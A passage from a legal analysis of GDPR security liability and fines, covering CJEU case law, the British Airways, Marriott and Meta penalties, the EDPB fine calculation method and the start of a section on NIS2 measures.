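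Clyde & Co complain that the German judges never examined whether the processor had protected the data properly against theft, as the Bulgarian judgment requires. But that judgment also makes a controller responsible if it made the breach possible by failing to comply with another GDPR obligation, and the GDPR does not allow companies to keep data longer than they need them. If the service had checked in 2019 that the data had been deleted, there would probably have been nothing to steal. It was liable for an omission that it could have avoided by sending an email, which is quite far from liability without fault.

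### When the court chooses the measures

In the Bulgarian case, the Court of Justice left the controller to choose the safeguards and the national court to assess them. It was much more specific in *Russmedia*, a Grand Chamber judgment of 2 December 2025, which it summarises in its *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026). An unknown person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace, using a woman's photographs and telephone number and falsely presenting her as offering sexual services. The operator removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it.

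The court treated the operator as a joint controller with the advertiser because the operator published the data partly for its own commercial purposes. The court then assessed the risk itself. Anyone on the internet can see and copy such an advertisement, so the victim may never get it erased. The likelihood of abuse is very high if people can advertise anonymously and post other people's data.

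The judges derived specific measures from this. An operator that knows, or should know, that users post advertisements containing sensitive data must identify those advertisements before publication and check who placed them. It must refuse an advertisement if the advertiser is not the person whose data it contains and cannot show that person's explicit consent or another legal ground. Article 32 also requires measures to prevent other sites from copying the advertisements unlawfully. Prompt removal was therefore not enough, and the operator could not use the legal exemption for hosting providers to avoid its GDPR duties.

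The more serious and obvious the risk, the less discretion the controller seems to have. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, finds no strict liability for copying by third parties. The operator has to prevent such copying as far as possible, but no website can stop a visitor from taking a screenshot, and it remains uncertain which technical measures would suffice. Woods also notes that the judgment depended on the presence of sensitive data, so it may not apply in the same way to a marketplace for used bicycles.

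### What carries over to fines

All these cases began as claims for damages, but much of their reasoning applies to regulators too. The Court of Justice was interpreting Articles 24 and 32, which data protection authorities also enforce, and national courts must follow its interpretation when they review fines. An authority that fined a company merely because it had been hacked, without examining its security measures, should lose on appeal.

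The burden of proof carries over only in part from damages claims to enforcement by an authority. The Court of Justice of the European Union called the controller's duty to prove appropriate security a "rule of general application" and derived it from articles that are not limited to damages. An authority can therefore ask a company to show that its safeguards were adequate, and can hold missing records against it. The presumption of fault, however, comes from the article on compensation. A fine is a punishment and requires intent or negligence, as the court held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), so an authority probably has to establish fault itself. Ropes & Gray's *CJEU AGs issue two opinions on GDPR liability* points out that negligence covers a wide range of situations, so this may not be very difficult.

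The degree of fault also affects fines but not damages. In *GP v juris GmbH*, the court held that judges cannot use the GDPR's criteria for fines to calculate compensation. A company with one modest weakness might therefore receive a small fine or none, and still have to compensate everyone the resulting breach harmed.

Bulgaria's data protection authority fined the revenue agency €2.6 million on 28 August 2019, about six weeks after the leak became public, for inadequate technical and organisational measures, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *National Revenue Agency*. The Sofia Regional Court upheld the fine in 2023, as Bulgarian National Radio reported in *National Revenue Agency will have to pay a EUR 2.6 million fine* (2023). The Sofia City Administrative Court later withdrew it, according to BTA's *Sofia Court Withdraws National Revenue Agency Sanction for Personal Data Leakage*.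 The withdrawal does not by itself defeat the claims of the people who sued, because a court can cancel a fine for reasons unrelated to whether the security was adequate.

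## What regulators found lacking at British Airways, Marriott and Meta

Penalty decisions usually show which safeguards an authority expected more clearly than damages cases do, because the authority can demand and examine a company's technical reports. The UK's Information Commissioner published two detailed decisions in October 2020, against British Airways (BA) and the hotel group Marriott. The UK had already left the EU, but the GDPR applied there until the end of that year, and the Commissioner acted as lead authority on behalf of the other European regulators. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for Meta, later fined the company in three cases that often appear in lists of security fines, but it found a breach of Article 32 in only one of them.

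### How an intruder got through British Airways

In a *Penalty Notice* (2020), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) divided the attack on British Airways (BA) into eight steps. On 22 June 2018, somebody logged in to BA's remote access system with the password of a person in Trinidad and Tobago who worked for Swissport, a cargo contractor. BA never found out how the intruder got the password. The system was supposed to give contractors access to only a few applications, but the intruder broke out of it into the wider network. A file there contained an administrator's username and password in plain text, and that account gave almost unrestricted access.

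On 26 July, the intruder reached log files with the details of about 108,000 payment cards. BA had no use for these logs, which came from a testing feature left on by mistake since December 2015. The intruder then changed the code of BA's website. For 15 days from 21 August, the site sent BAways.com, a domain the intruder owned, a copy of the card details customers entered. BA learned of this from a third party on 5 September, stopped the leak within 90 minutes and told the regulator the next day.

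BA estimated that the intruder may have reached the data of 429,612 people. The total includes 244,000 customers whose names, addresses, card numbers and security codes were exposed, 77,000 with only card numbers and codes exposed, 108,000 with only card numbers exposed, and up to 612 loyalty accounts. A later passage of the same decision gives 185,000 customers with compromised card data, including 77,000 whose security codes were exposed. The two sets of card figures are inconsistent, and BA had notified about 536,000 customers, so the total is best treated as an estimate.

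The ICO found something missing at almost every step, and usually cited a document that described the remedy.

| What the intruder did | What BA lacked | Where BA could have read about it |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in with a contractor's password | A second login factor or an equivalent restriction | BA's own policy of October 2017; US government guidance of 2016 |
| Broke out of the remote access system | Blocks on software that contractors did not need; wider security testing | A 2016 white paper by Citrix, which made the system, and the security firm Mandiant |
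| Found an administrator's password | Safe storage of such passwords | Guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, February 2018 |
| Turned a guest account into an administrator account | Alerts for such changes and for failed logins | Microsoft's warnings about guest accounts |
| Read stored card details | Code reviews that looked for unnecessary logging | The payment card industry's security standard |
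| Changed the website's code | Automatic detection of changed files | The same standard |

BA did worst on the first step. Its policy required a second login factor for all remote access, including by contractors, but 13 of the 243 applications on the system did not require one. BA said it had assessed the risk of these applications separately, but it could not find a copy of the assessment, which was already old by 2018.

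The Commissioner would have let BA choose any one of three measures: requiring a second factor at login, accepting logins only from known internet addresses, or using a different type of encrypted connection. The Court of Justice later recognised this kind of discretion in the Bulgarian tax agency case. But BA had departed from its own default without putting anything in its place.

The Commissioner described these options as mature and affordable but didn't publish a cost estimate. Cost was hardly an issue for several of the other measures, because they came with the Microsoft software that BA already used.

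### What BA said in its defence

BA argued that the Commissioner had set too high a standard and was judging with hindsight. It also argued that the attackers were sophisticated and might have found another way in if BA had blocked this one. The Commissioner answered that large companies face sophisticated attacks all the time, that many of the techniques used here were well known, and that the possibility of another route did not excuse BA for leaving this one open.

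That answer is convincing for a fine, because a regulator penalises inadequate security and does not have to prove that better security would have protected the data. It would be less complete in a claim for damages, where causation matters.

The dates support the Commissioner's claim that she was not fining BA simply because someone had attacked it. She found that the infringement lasted 103 days, from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, to 5 September. The attacker gained access on 22 June, so BA had been in breach of its security duty for four weeks before this attack began.

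BA also asked for credit for its overall security and its GDPR preparation programme. The Commissioner gave it little, because the programme had missed weaknesses that were easy to fix. When BA objected that airlines should not have to meet the same standards as other industries, the Commissioner replied that the question was whether a particular company had taken appropriate steps for the data it handled.

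BA's weakest argument was probably that breaches of payment card data are "an entirely commonplace phenomenon" and so cause customers little distress. The Commissioner thought this trivialised a serious failure. The argument also undermines the rest of BA's defence, because a company that considers such breaches commonplace has good reason to prepare for one.

### The network that Marriott bought

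An intruder broke into the systems of Starwood, a rival hotel group, in 2014 and was still there when Marriott bought Starwood in September 2016. According to Stephenson Harwood's *An analysis of the Monetary Penalty Notice* (2020), the intruder installed remote control software, collected login details from the computers' memory and exported data into files, possibly to copy them. On 7 September 2018, the intruder set off an alert on a table of payment card details. Accenture, the contractor that managed the database, told Marriott a day later.

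The usual figure for the size of the Marriott breach, 339 million, is a number of guest records, though law firms including Simmons & Simmons, in *Marriott penalty notice* (2020), give it as a number of customers. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which investigated the same breach, refers to "up to approximately 339 million records", and one guest can have several. Of these records, 30.1 million related to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and 7 million to the UK, according to the ICO press release reprinted by Dissent (2020) in *ICO fines Marriott International Inc £18.4million*.

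The ICO could penalise only what happened after the GDPR took effect, so its findings cover 25 May to 17 September 2018 and leave out most of the four years. It identified four failings:

- Marriott did not monitor privileged accounts well enough to notice unusual activity once somebody was inside.
- It set alerts only on database tables with payment card details, and did not log the creation of files, so the intruder could export whole tables unnoticed.
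- It did not restrict which software could run on its critical systems.
- It encrypted card data and some passport numbers but left other passport numbers readable, without a good reason for the difference.

The second failing is the most telling because one of the few alerts Marriott had set finally exposed the intruder, which suggests that alerts on the other tables could have done so earlier. The ICO accepted that card data might deserve extra alerts, but not that other personal data could go without any. Mass exports were also so rare in normal business that logging them would have produced few false alarms.

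Marriott pointed out that it had planned to retire the Starwood network. It had meant to move the data to its own systems before the GDPR applied, but the move was delayed until the end of 2018. The ICO agreed that an approaching shutdown can affect which measures are appropriate, but a company must still protect the data in the meantime. Employing Accenture did not reduce Marriott's responsibility either. Marriott also argued that encrypting more data would have been impractical, and the ICO answered that dedicated hardware, for example, can decrypt records quickly.

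The ICO sided with Marriott on one point, concluding that the company did not breach the GDPR by relying on independent assessors of compliance with the payment card standard for advice about multi-factor login in parts of the Starwood network. A company can therefore sometimes defend a security gap by showing that it took competent outside advice.

The ICO used the payment card standard differently in the two cases. It counted BA's failure to follow the standard as evidence of poor security, but did not accept that following it proved Marriott's security was good overall. The difference is defensible because the standard was meant to protect card data, not passport numbers. Clifford Chance's *UK Information Commissioner Imposes Second Significantly Reduced GDPR Penalty* (2020) reports that the Marriott decision treats industry standards as evidence of the state of the art, and such evidence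 can count for or against a company.

### From £183 million to £20 million

In July 2019, the ICO announced that it intended to fine BA £183.39 million and Marriott £99,200,396 (the Marriott figure is from Hospitality Net's *Marriott International Update on Starwood Reservation Database Security Incident*). The final fines were £20 million for BA and £18.4 million for Marriott.

| Stage | British Airways | Marriott |
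|---|---|---|
| Proposed fine, July 2019 | £183.39 million | £99.2 million |
| New figure for the seriousness of the infringement | £30 million | £28 million |
| After 20% off for mitigating factors | £24 million | £22.4 million |
| After the Covid-19 reduction (final fine) | £20 million | £18.4 million |

The pandemic accounts for only about £4 million of the reduction in each fine. Replacing the proposed fine with the new figure accounts for 94% of BA's total reduction and 88% of Marriott's.

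The ICO had based the proposed fines on an unpublished draft procedure that relied heavily on turnover. After both companies objected, it told them in December 2019 that it would no longer use the procedure. It calculated the fines afresh and did not present the lower figures as a discount. It still treated turnover as relevant, and insisted that the proposed £183 million had not served as a starting point for BA's final fine. Stephenson Harwood complains that, in the Marriott decision, the ICO avoids explaining the drop. The explanation is thin, because neither company can see how the ICO arrived at £30 million for BA or £28 million for Marriott.

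The 20% reductions are easier to understand. Both companies acted quickly to limit the damage, and the ICO thought the publicity had warned other companies. It gave Marriott credit for spending more on security but none for the $50 million Marriott said it had spent on helping customers.

The ICO had provisionally found that BA infringed Article 25, on data protection by design, and that Marriott infringed its duties to notify the regulator and its customers. It later dropped all three findings, although it maintained that Article 25 applied in BA's case. It kept its core criticism of each company's security but cut BA's fine by 89% and Marriott's by 81%, so the size of a fine is a poor measure of how bad the security was.

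Neither BA nor Marriott admitted liability. Marriott International (2020) announced that it would not appeal, and BA did not appeal either, so no tribunal tested the ICO's reasoning.

### Meta's three fines rest on different duties

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024) announced a €91 million fine against Meta in September 2024. It had opened its inquiry in April 2019, after Meta reported that it had inadvertently stored some users' passwords in plain text on its internal systems. Websites normally store a scrambled version, which lets them check a login without keeping the password itself. The regulator did not find that anyone outside Meta had obtained the passwords, but Meta's staff could have read them.

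The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* bases its security findings on Article 32(1) and on Article 5(1)(f), the GDPR's general principle of secure processing. Meta also notified the regulator too late and twice failed to document a breach, in January 2019. The €91 million fine covers all of these infringements, not only the weak security.

The €251 million fine of December 2024 concerned stolen access tokens, the digital keys that keep a user logged in. Facebook's "View As" feature showed users how their profile looked to somebody else. Combined with a tool for uploading birthday videos, it could generate a token for the other person's account. In September 2018, attackers used this flaw to get into about 29 million accounts worldwide, some 3 million of them in the European Economic Area.

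The Irish regulator fined Meta €130 million for infringing Article 25(1), on data protection by design, and €110 million for infringing Article 25(2), which requires companies to process only necessary data by default. The other €11 million was for an incomplete breach notification and poor documentation. The regulator did not base the fine on Article 32, which covers security, although the breach looks like a security failure. Meta said that it would appeal.

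Meta's €265 million fine of November 2022 was based entirely on Article 25. Facebook and Instagram let people find their friends by uploading phone numbers. Scrapers uploaded huge quantities of numbers and matched them to profiles, and data on about 533 million users later appeared online. The tools worked as Meta had built them and the scrapers did not need to break in, so a duty about design fits these facts better than one about security.

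| Announced | What happened | Articles infringed | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Scraping of profile data | 25(1), 25(2) | €265 million |
| September 2024 | Passwords in plain text | 5(1)(f), 32(1), 33(1), 33(5) | €91 million |
| December 2024 | Theft of access tokens | 25(1), 25(2), 33(3), 33(5) | €251 million |

The three decisions imposed €607 million in apparent security fines, but only €91 million of that, or 15%, comes from a decision that found a breach of Article 32. The rest was for other breaches, so the total overstates how severely regulators punish weak security.

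Under Article 32, a company can argue that it secured its system adequately. That argument does not answer a regulator who asks, under Article 25, why the system exposed so much in the first place. The scraping case shows that the two articles can impose different duties, although BA had argued that in its own case Article 25 merely duplicated Article 32.

Meta had also received a €17 million fine in March 2022, after twelve breach notifications, because it could not readily demonstrate which security measures it had in place. The fine was for breaching the accountability requirements in Articles 5(2) and 24(1), not for having measures that were too weak.

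### The newer fines concern familiar gaps

The ICO fined Capita, a British outsourcing company, £14 million in October 2025 over a March 2023 breach in which intruders stole data on 6.6 million people. Capita's systems raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes of an employee downloading a malicious file, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the device, although its own target was one hour. Capita also had not properly separated its levels of administrator accounts, and had ignored at least three warnings about this. The ICO had first proposed a fine of £45 million, before Capita admitted liability and agreed not to appeal. The ICO applied the UK's own version of the GDPR, which has the same wording on security but no longer binds anyone in the EU.

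In January 2026, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the telecoms company Free Mobile €27 million and its sister company Free €15 million. In October 2024, an intruder had gained access to data on 24 million subscriber contracts, including some bank account numbers. The CNIL found that the login for employees' remote connections was too weak and that the companies' systems for detecting unusual behaviour did not work well. The fines also penalised both companies for telling customers too little about the breach, and Free Mobile for keeping former customers' data for too long. Free said it would appeal to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

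The CNIL also fined France Travail, the public employment service, €5 million in January 2026. Intruders had tricked their way into the accounts of advisers at partner organisations that help disabled people find work. France Travail had identified most of the appropriate safeguards in its own impact assessments but had not introduced them.

Remote login and monitoring were weak at British Airways in 2018 and at Free in 2024. For most of this period, regulators have enforced measures that security specialists already considered standard.

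### Why published guidance and company policies matter so much

In these cases, the regulators mostly asked whether the company could have known about the risk and whether a remedy was available at the time. They could answer both questions by pointing to published guidance. The ICO cited its own advice for small businesses against BA, reasoning that advice a small firm can follow applies all the more to an airline.

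BA objected that several of the guidance documents were not prescriptive requirements, and the Commissioner agreed. A company may depart from guidance, but it then needs a reason and preferably a record of that reason. The lack of a risk assessment badly damaged BA's case because nobody could tell whether BA had weighed the risk, the cost or the alternatives.

This method sets a fairly low standard. The ICO described multi-factor login as a solution the industry had long known about. On the three-level scale from the Kalkar case, that is at the level of generally recognised technical rules, below the state of the art. The decisions therefore show what happens to companies that lack basic measures, but give much less guidance on a company that has them and declines a newer, better one. The method is also hard to apply when a technology is so new that nobody has published guidance on it.

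If regulators use a company's own policies as evidence against it, as the ICO did with BA's promise of a second login factor for all remote access, a cautious lawyer might advise clients to promise less. Promising less probably wouldn't have helped BA much, because the US guidance also recommended multi-factor login, and a company without a policy would struggle to show that it had thought about the risk. The danger is greater where outside guidance is scarce and regulators judge a company mainly against its own promises.

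### How much of this is hindsight?

People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) by asking participants whether a city should take, or should have taken, a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those deciding beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. More than half of those who knew that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking it. Warning participants about the bias made no significant difference.

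A security regulator is in the second group. The Commissioner acknowledged in the BA decision that she must avoid "reasoning purely with the benefit of hindsight", but the experiment suggests that intending to avoid it is not enough. The structure of the decision makes the problem worse, because the ICO followed the intruder's path and listed what would have stopped or slowed the attack at each step. One could probably draw up such a list for any successful attack on a network as large as BA's, however good its security was.

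Evidence from before the breach protects against hindsight better than a promise to be fair. A useful test is whether a competent auditor, visiting in May 2018 and knowing nothing about the attack to come, would have raised the same point. The auditor would clearly have raised the missing multi-factor authentication, which could be found by comparing BA's system with BA's policy, and would also have raised the administrator's password stored in plain text. The test is harder to apply to the software that BA should have blocked. BA had restricted some risky tools and left others available, and it is easier to see which ones mattered once an intruder has used them.

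To show that breaking out of the remote access system was a known risk, the ICO cited a Citrix blog post from April 2019, seven months after the attack ended. That post is not evidence of what BA should have known in 2018, but the finding stands because the ICO also cited the 2016 white paper.

Capita and France Travail have much weaker grounds to complain that they were judged in hindsight. Capita had received repeated warnings about its administrator accounts beforehand, and France Travail had already written down the measures it needed.

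### The companies that nobody examines

Each of the fined companies came to the regulator's attention because something had gone wrong. Companies with equally weak security that happen to avoid an incident seldom face an investigation. The ICO's enforcement policy at the time reinforced this pattern by making a penalty more likely where a breach had affected many people or caused harm.

Suppose there are 1,000 retailers like the one in the earlier example, with a 3.5% yearly chance of losing the database without multi-factor login and a 1% chance with it. Half of them use it. In an average year, 17 or 18 of the 500 retailers without it suffer a breach, as do 5 of the 500 with it. A regulator that investigates only breaches will find multi-factor login missing in 78% of its cases. It may conclude that it is catching the right companies, which is partly true because the measure does reduce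 the risk, but it never examines the more than 480 other retailers that lack multi-factor login and had no breach that year.

The fines do not show that BA or Marriott had worse security than their competitors, because nobody has published a comparable examination of airlines and hotel groups that did not report a breach. The companies that most need an inspection may be the least likely to get one, since a company has to notice a breach before it can report it. Marriott did not notice its intruder for four years, and the ICO doubted whether BA would ever have found the one in its systems.

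Regulators have also issued fines where no theft of data was known. The CNIL fined Infogreffe, a French website for company records, €250,000 in September 2022 after a complaint by a single user. Its passwords were too weak, and it sent them by email and stored them in readable form. Meta's password case was another example, although Meta itself had to report the problem. The GDPR lets authorities audit companies without waiting for a breach, but few large fines have resulted from such audits.

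An authority that investigates a breach and finds the security adequate usually closes the case without publishing a detailed decision. Other companies can therefore learn a lot about which measures fell short, but very little about which were good enough. Marriott's reliance on its assessors is one of the few public examples of a defence that worked, and it was published only because the ICO fined Marriott for something else.

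## How fines for inadequate measures are calculated

British Airways and Marriott never learned how the UK regulator had arrived at the figures on which it based their fines. The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) now give the EU's data protection authorities a common method. An authority identifies the conduct it is punishing, sets a starting amount (which involves most of the arithmetic), adjusts it for the company's behaviour, checks it against the legal maximum, and asks whether the result is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

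### Why the legal basis matters

The authority begins by deciding whether the company did one thing wrong or several. Suppose a company has no procedure for reviewing its website's security, doesn't tell employees how it uses their data and fails to report a leak of its suppliers' data. These failures are unrelated, so the authority can impose three fines, and no single maximum applies to the total. If several infringements arise from "the same or linked processing operations", the total may not exceed the maximum for the gravest one.

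The GDPR caps fines at €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of Article 32, on security, and at €20 million or 4% for breaches of the basic principles in Article 5. In both cases the higher figure applies, which is the percentage once turnover exceeds €500 million.

Article 5(1)(f) includes secure processing among those principles, so the same weak login system can breach both articles. Ireland's authority cited both in its decision on Meta's plain-text passwords. Citing both doubles the maximum fine, and the starting amount doubles too because it is a percentage of the maximum.

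A company can object that Article 32 is the detailed version of Article 5(1)(f). The EDPB accepts the general principle of law that a specific provision displaces a general one if both pursue the same objective. But it adds that a detailed provision does not always cover the whole of a principle, and where it doesn't, the authority can apply both. The EDPB does not say how much of the security principle lies outside Article 32. In its examples of weak security, which involve a hospital, a car rental platform and a sunglasses shop, it applies only Article 32 and the lower maximum.

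### From seriousness to a starting amount

To rate an infringement, the authority considers its nature, gravity and duration, how many people it affected and how badly, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, and how sensitive the data were. The rating determines the range for the starting amount:

- low seriousness: 0 to 10% of the legal maximum
- medium seriousness: 10 to 20%
- high seriousness: 20 to 100%

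The EDPB's example of medium seriousness is a hospital that restricted access to patient files by department. Staff who moved to another department kept their old access. At least 150 of the hospital's 3,500 employees had the wrong permissions, which exposed at least 20,000 files, and the hospital could show 16 instances of staff using these permissions to view files. The authority in the example gives significant weight to the sensitivity of health data. It weighs this against the small number of patients known to be affected, but notes that the flaw put many more at risk. It treats the hospital's slight negligence as neutral because the hospital had taken other steps to restrict access.

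For companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, the authority may then reduce the starting amount to a fraction of itself.

| Annual turnover | Fraction of the starting amount that remains |
|---|---|
| Up to €2 million | 0.2–0.4% |
| €2–10 million | 0.3–2% |
| €10–50 million | 1.5–10% |
| €50–100 million | 8–20% |
| €100–250 million | 15–50% |
| €250–500 million | 40–100% |
| Above €500 million | No reduction |

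The upper end of each range of fractions is the top turnover in its band divided by €500 million. For a company at the top of the €10–50 million band, for example, the fraction is 50/500, or 10%. This turns a fixed maximum, which would ruin a small company, into roughly the same share of turnover that a large company would pay.

### Two companies with the same weakness

Suppose a multinational with a turnover of €20 billion and the online retailer from the earlier example, with a turnover of €40 million, both breach Article 32 by not requiring a second login factor for remote access. The authority rates both breaches as medium and chooses the middle of the range, 15% of the maximum.

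It then turns to aggravating and mitigating factors. The EDPB refuses to set percentages for these but gives examples. A sports club's fine rises from €2 million to €2.6 million because it had committed nearly the same infringement two years earlier. The car rental platform's fine falls from €260,000 to €225,000 because it helped customers replace their identity documents. We assume here that both companies get 25% added for an earlier security breach and 10% taken off for helping their customers.

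| Step | €20 billion company | €40 million retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum under Article 32 | €400 million | €10 million |
| Range for medium seriousness | €40–80 million | €1–2 million |
| Starting amount at 15% | €60 million | €1.5 million |
| After the turnover adjustment | €60 million | €120,000 |
| After a net increase of 15% | €69 million | €138,000 |
| The same breach with Article 5(1)(f) added | €138 million | €276,000 |

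The retailer's starting amount is reduced to 8% (40/500). Both companies face a fine of 0.3% of turnover before the authority considers their behaviour.

A company should not expect the third step to reduce its fine by much. A clean record is neutral because compliance is the norm. Ordinary cooperation and legally required breach reports are also neutral. Security measures reduce the fine only if they went beyond what the GDPR requires, which will be rare in a case about inadequate security. The fine can increase if the company profited from the infringement or avoided costs through it.

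Both fines are far below the legal maximum, so the fourth step does not change them. In the last step, the authority can raise a fine that would not deter or lower one that is disproportionate. It can also reduce a fine that the company cannot pay, but poor financial health is not enough, and there must be objective evidence that the full amount would irretrievably endanger the business.

The retailer's fine does not look very dissuasive. A second login factor would have cost it €40,000 a year. Without one, it has a 3.5% chance of a breach each year, so even if every breach led to a fine of €138,000, the expected fine would be about €4,800 a year. The fine would have to exceed €1.1 million for the expected fine to outweigh the saving. The EDPB recognises that deterrence depends on the likelihood of a fine as well as its size, and lets authorities apply a multiplier, but an eightfold increase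 would be hard to defend as proportionate. Claims for damages may worry the retailer more, since it would owe €400,000 if one customer in a hundred recovered €20.

### A fine requires fault

The Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that a company can be fined under the GDPR only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The case concerned a German property company with some 163,000 homes, which kept tenants' payslips, tax records and health insurance data in an electronic archive. Berlin's data protection authority inspected it in June 2017 and told the company to erase documents it no longer needed. The company replied that this was impossible for technical and legal reasons. In October 2019 the authority fined it about €14.4 million, plus 15 small fines concerning individual tenants.

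A Berlin court dismissed the case because German law allowed a fine against a company only if a manager or other representative had committed the offence. The Court of Justice rejected that condition and held that a company is liable for infringements by anyone who acts on its behalf in the course of its business. The authority does not have to name the person or show that management knew.

But the court also ruled out fines without fault. Germany, Estonia, Norway and the Council of the EU had argued that the GDPR left member states free to allow them. The court replied that the GDPR sets the same conditions for fines in every member state, and that fault is one of them. The threshold for fault is fairly low, since an authority can fine a company that "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if the company did not realise it was breaking the GDPR.

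In security cases, the requirement of fault will seldom protect a company that ignored a well-known weakness, since the EDPB lists failing to install updates on time as a sign of negligence. It probably matters most for a company whose measures were inadequate but which had good reason to think they were adequate, for example because a competent auditor had approved them. Intent is more serious than negligence, but the two can be hard to tell apart. The EDPB treats acting "in disregard for existing policies" as a sign of intent, but failing to "read and abide by" them as a sign of negligence. British Airways' failure to enforce its login policy could have been classed as either.

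The case returned to Berlin, where a regional court ruled on 9 June 2026 that the company could reasonably have protected former tenants' data better and deleted them on time, but cut the fine by 94%, to €900,000. The city's data protection authority welcomed the finding in a press release, *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)* (2026), which does not mention the reduction. According to Lauwereys (2026), in *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction*, the judges gave the company credit for cooperating and for working on a compliant system. Ordinary cooperation would not have reduced the fine under the EDPB's method, but the guidelines are addressed to authorities, and a court can weigh the same facts differently. Both sides could still appeal when MLex's *Deutsche Wohnen's 2019 GDPR fine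 cut from €14.5m to €0.9m* (2026) reported the ruling.

### Whose turnover counts

The percentages apply to the turnover of the whole "undertaking", a term from competition law for an economic unit that may contain several companies. If a parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary, the authority may presume that they form one unit unless the parent proves otherwise.

The Court of Justice explained the role of group turnover in calculating fines in *ILVA* (2025). ILVA, a Danish furniture chain, was accused of mishandling the data of at least 350,000 former customers. Danish courts impose GDPR fines, and the prosecutor asked for 1.5 million kroner (about €201,000), based partly on the turnover of ILVA's parent group. The court in Aarhus considered only ILVA's own turnover, found that ILVA had acted negligently rather than intentionally, and set the fine at 100,000 kroner (about €13,400).

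On appeal, the Court of Justice held that group turnover determines the maximum fine. According to the figures before the court, ILVA had a turnover of about €241 million and the group €881 million, so using group turnover would raise the higher GDPR maximum from €20 million to about €35 million. The judges added that setting the maximum is separate from calculating the fine, which depends on the infringement and the company's conduct. But a fine must also reflect the payer's real economic capacity, so the authority should consider whether the company belongs to a larger group. The judgment follows the Advocate General's opinion, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*.

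Large groups can use *ILVA* to argue against the EDPB's second step. Above €500 million in turnover, the starting amount is a percentage of a maximum that is itself a percentage of turnover, so the group's size directly affects the fine as well as the maximum. The argument probably does not defeat the method, because the court accepts that economic capacity matters and the authority can still depart from the starting amount. It is more persuasive where a small subsidiary acted alone and the group gained nothing.

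### The maximums under the other laws

| Law | Maximum fine | For the €20 billion company |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | €10 million or 2% | €400 million |
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(f) | €20 million or 4% | €800 million |
| NIS2, essential entities | At least €10 million or 2% | €400 million |
| NIS2, important entities | At least €7 million or 1.4% | €280 million |
| DSA | 6% | €1.2 billion |
| AI Act, Article 101 | €15 million or 3% | €600 million |

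Where the table gives two figures, the higher one applies. The NIS2 figures are the lowest maximum fines that member states may set, so a national law can set a higher maximum.

The ranking changes for a small company. With a turnover of €40 million, the maximum fine under the DSA would be €2.4 million, because the DSA sets no fixed amount as an alternative to the percentage of turnover. The maximum under the AI Act would be €15 million, or 37.5% of turnover. Few very large platforms have turnover that low, but an AI developer might if it trains an expensive model with investors' money before it has many customers.

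The maximum fines under the GDPR and NIS2 cannot always be added together. One intrusion can reveal breaches of both laws, but once a data protection authority has fined the organisation, the cybersecurity authority cannot fine it again for the same conduct. The cybersecurity authority can still order the organisation to improve its security.

The Commission does not appear to have published a method for calculating fines under the DSA or the AI Act, as the EDPB has for the GDPR. Both laws allow these fines only for intentional or negligent infringements, and require the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission must also consider whether the infringement has happened before under the DSA, and proportionality and the provider's commitments, including those in a code of practice, under the AI Act. Companies have to infer the Commission's approach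 from individual decisions, such as its DSA fine on the shopping platform Temu.

The Commission does have a method for competition cases, dating from 2006, which takes up to 30% of the sales to which the infringement relates and multiplies that by the number of years the infringement lasted. This suits a cartel in lift maintenance, where the affected sales are easy to identify. It is much harder to apply to a free app that failed to protect teenagers, or to a model whose developer assessed its risks badly but which has not yet harmed anybody. The EDPB's bands, which require only a maximum fine and a judgement about seriousness, would be easier to use, though nothing obliges the Commission to adopt them. The fine for a medium breach by the €20 billion company would then start at €120–240 million under the DSA and €60–120 million under the AI Act.

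### Is the precision false?

The percentages make the method look more exact than it is. The starting amount depends on the seriousness rating, and no set number of victims or months separates a medium breach from a high one. For the €20 billion company, the starting amount for a highly serious breach of Article 32 could be anywhere from €80 million to €400 million. Outsiders can't check the calculation either, since the EDPB does not require authorities to disclose the starting amount or what each factor added. The guidelines are also not fully consistent. They describe the sports club's €2 million as "at the very top of the category", but their table puts the top for a company of that size at €10 million. The example seems to be left over from the 2022 draft.

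The EDPB replies that calculating a fine is "no mere mathematical exercise". It wants authorities to use the same starting point but does not expect them all to reach the same result. It also relies on settled case law that guidance need not let a company calculate its fine in advance. This is sensible, because a company that knew the exact fine for weak security could decide to pay it. The National Law Review's *Thought Top 250 GDPR Fines Were High* similarly argues that the draft's arithmetic covers only the starting amount, so any comparison with past fines is flawed.

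This is a fair answer to the objection that the formula dictates the fine, but it does not help a company understand why its breach was rated high. The law firm Freshfields finds the turnover adjustments in the final version more prescriptive than those in the draft, although authorities remain free to ignore them. Weber and Rotter (2022) expected the draft to raise fines across Europe significantly. Under the bands, the starting amount for even a breach rated medium, by a group the size of ILVA's, would be about €3.5 million where the higher maximum applies. That is about 17 times the fine the Danish prosecutor had asked for.

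## NIS2's listed measures and two tiers of supervision

Under the GDPR, companies have to work out from guidance and past fines which safeguards they need, and authorities mostly learn about weak security from breaches. To improve on both points, NIS2 lists ten kinds of measure that every organisation it covers must take and lets authorities inspect the more critical organisations before anything has gone wrong. The list is now very detailed for some digital companies, but little enforcement has been published so far.

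### From ten headings to a long annex

Article 21(2) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), to give NIS2 its formal name, requires measures that cover at least:

- (a) risk analysis and security policies
- (b) incident handling
- (c) business continuity, such as backups, and crisis management
- (d) the security of suppliers
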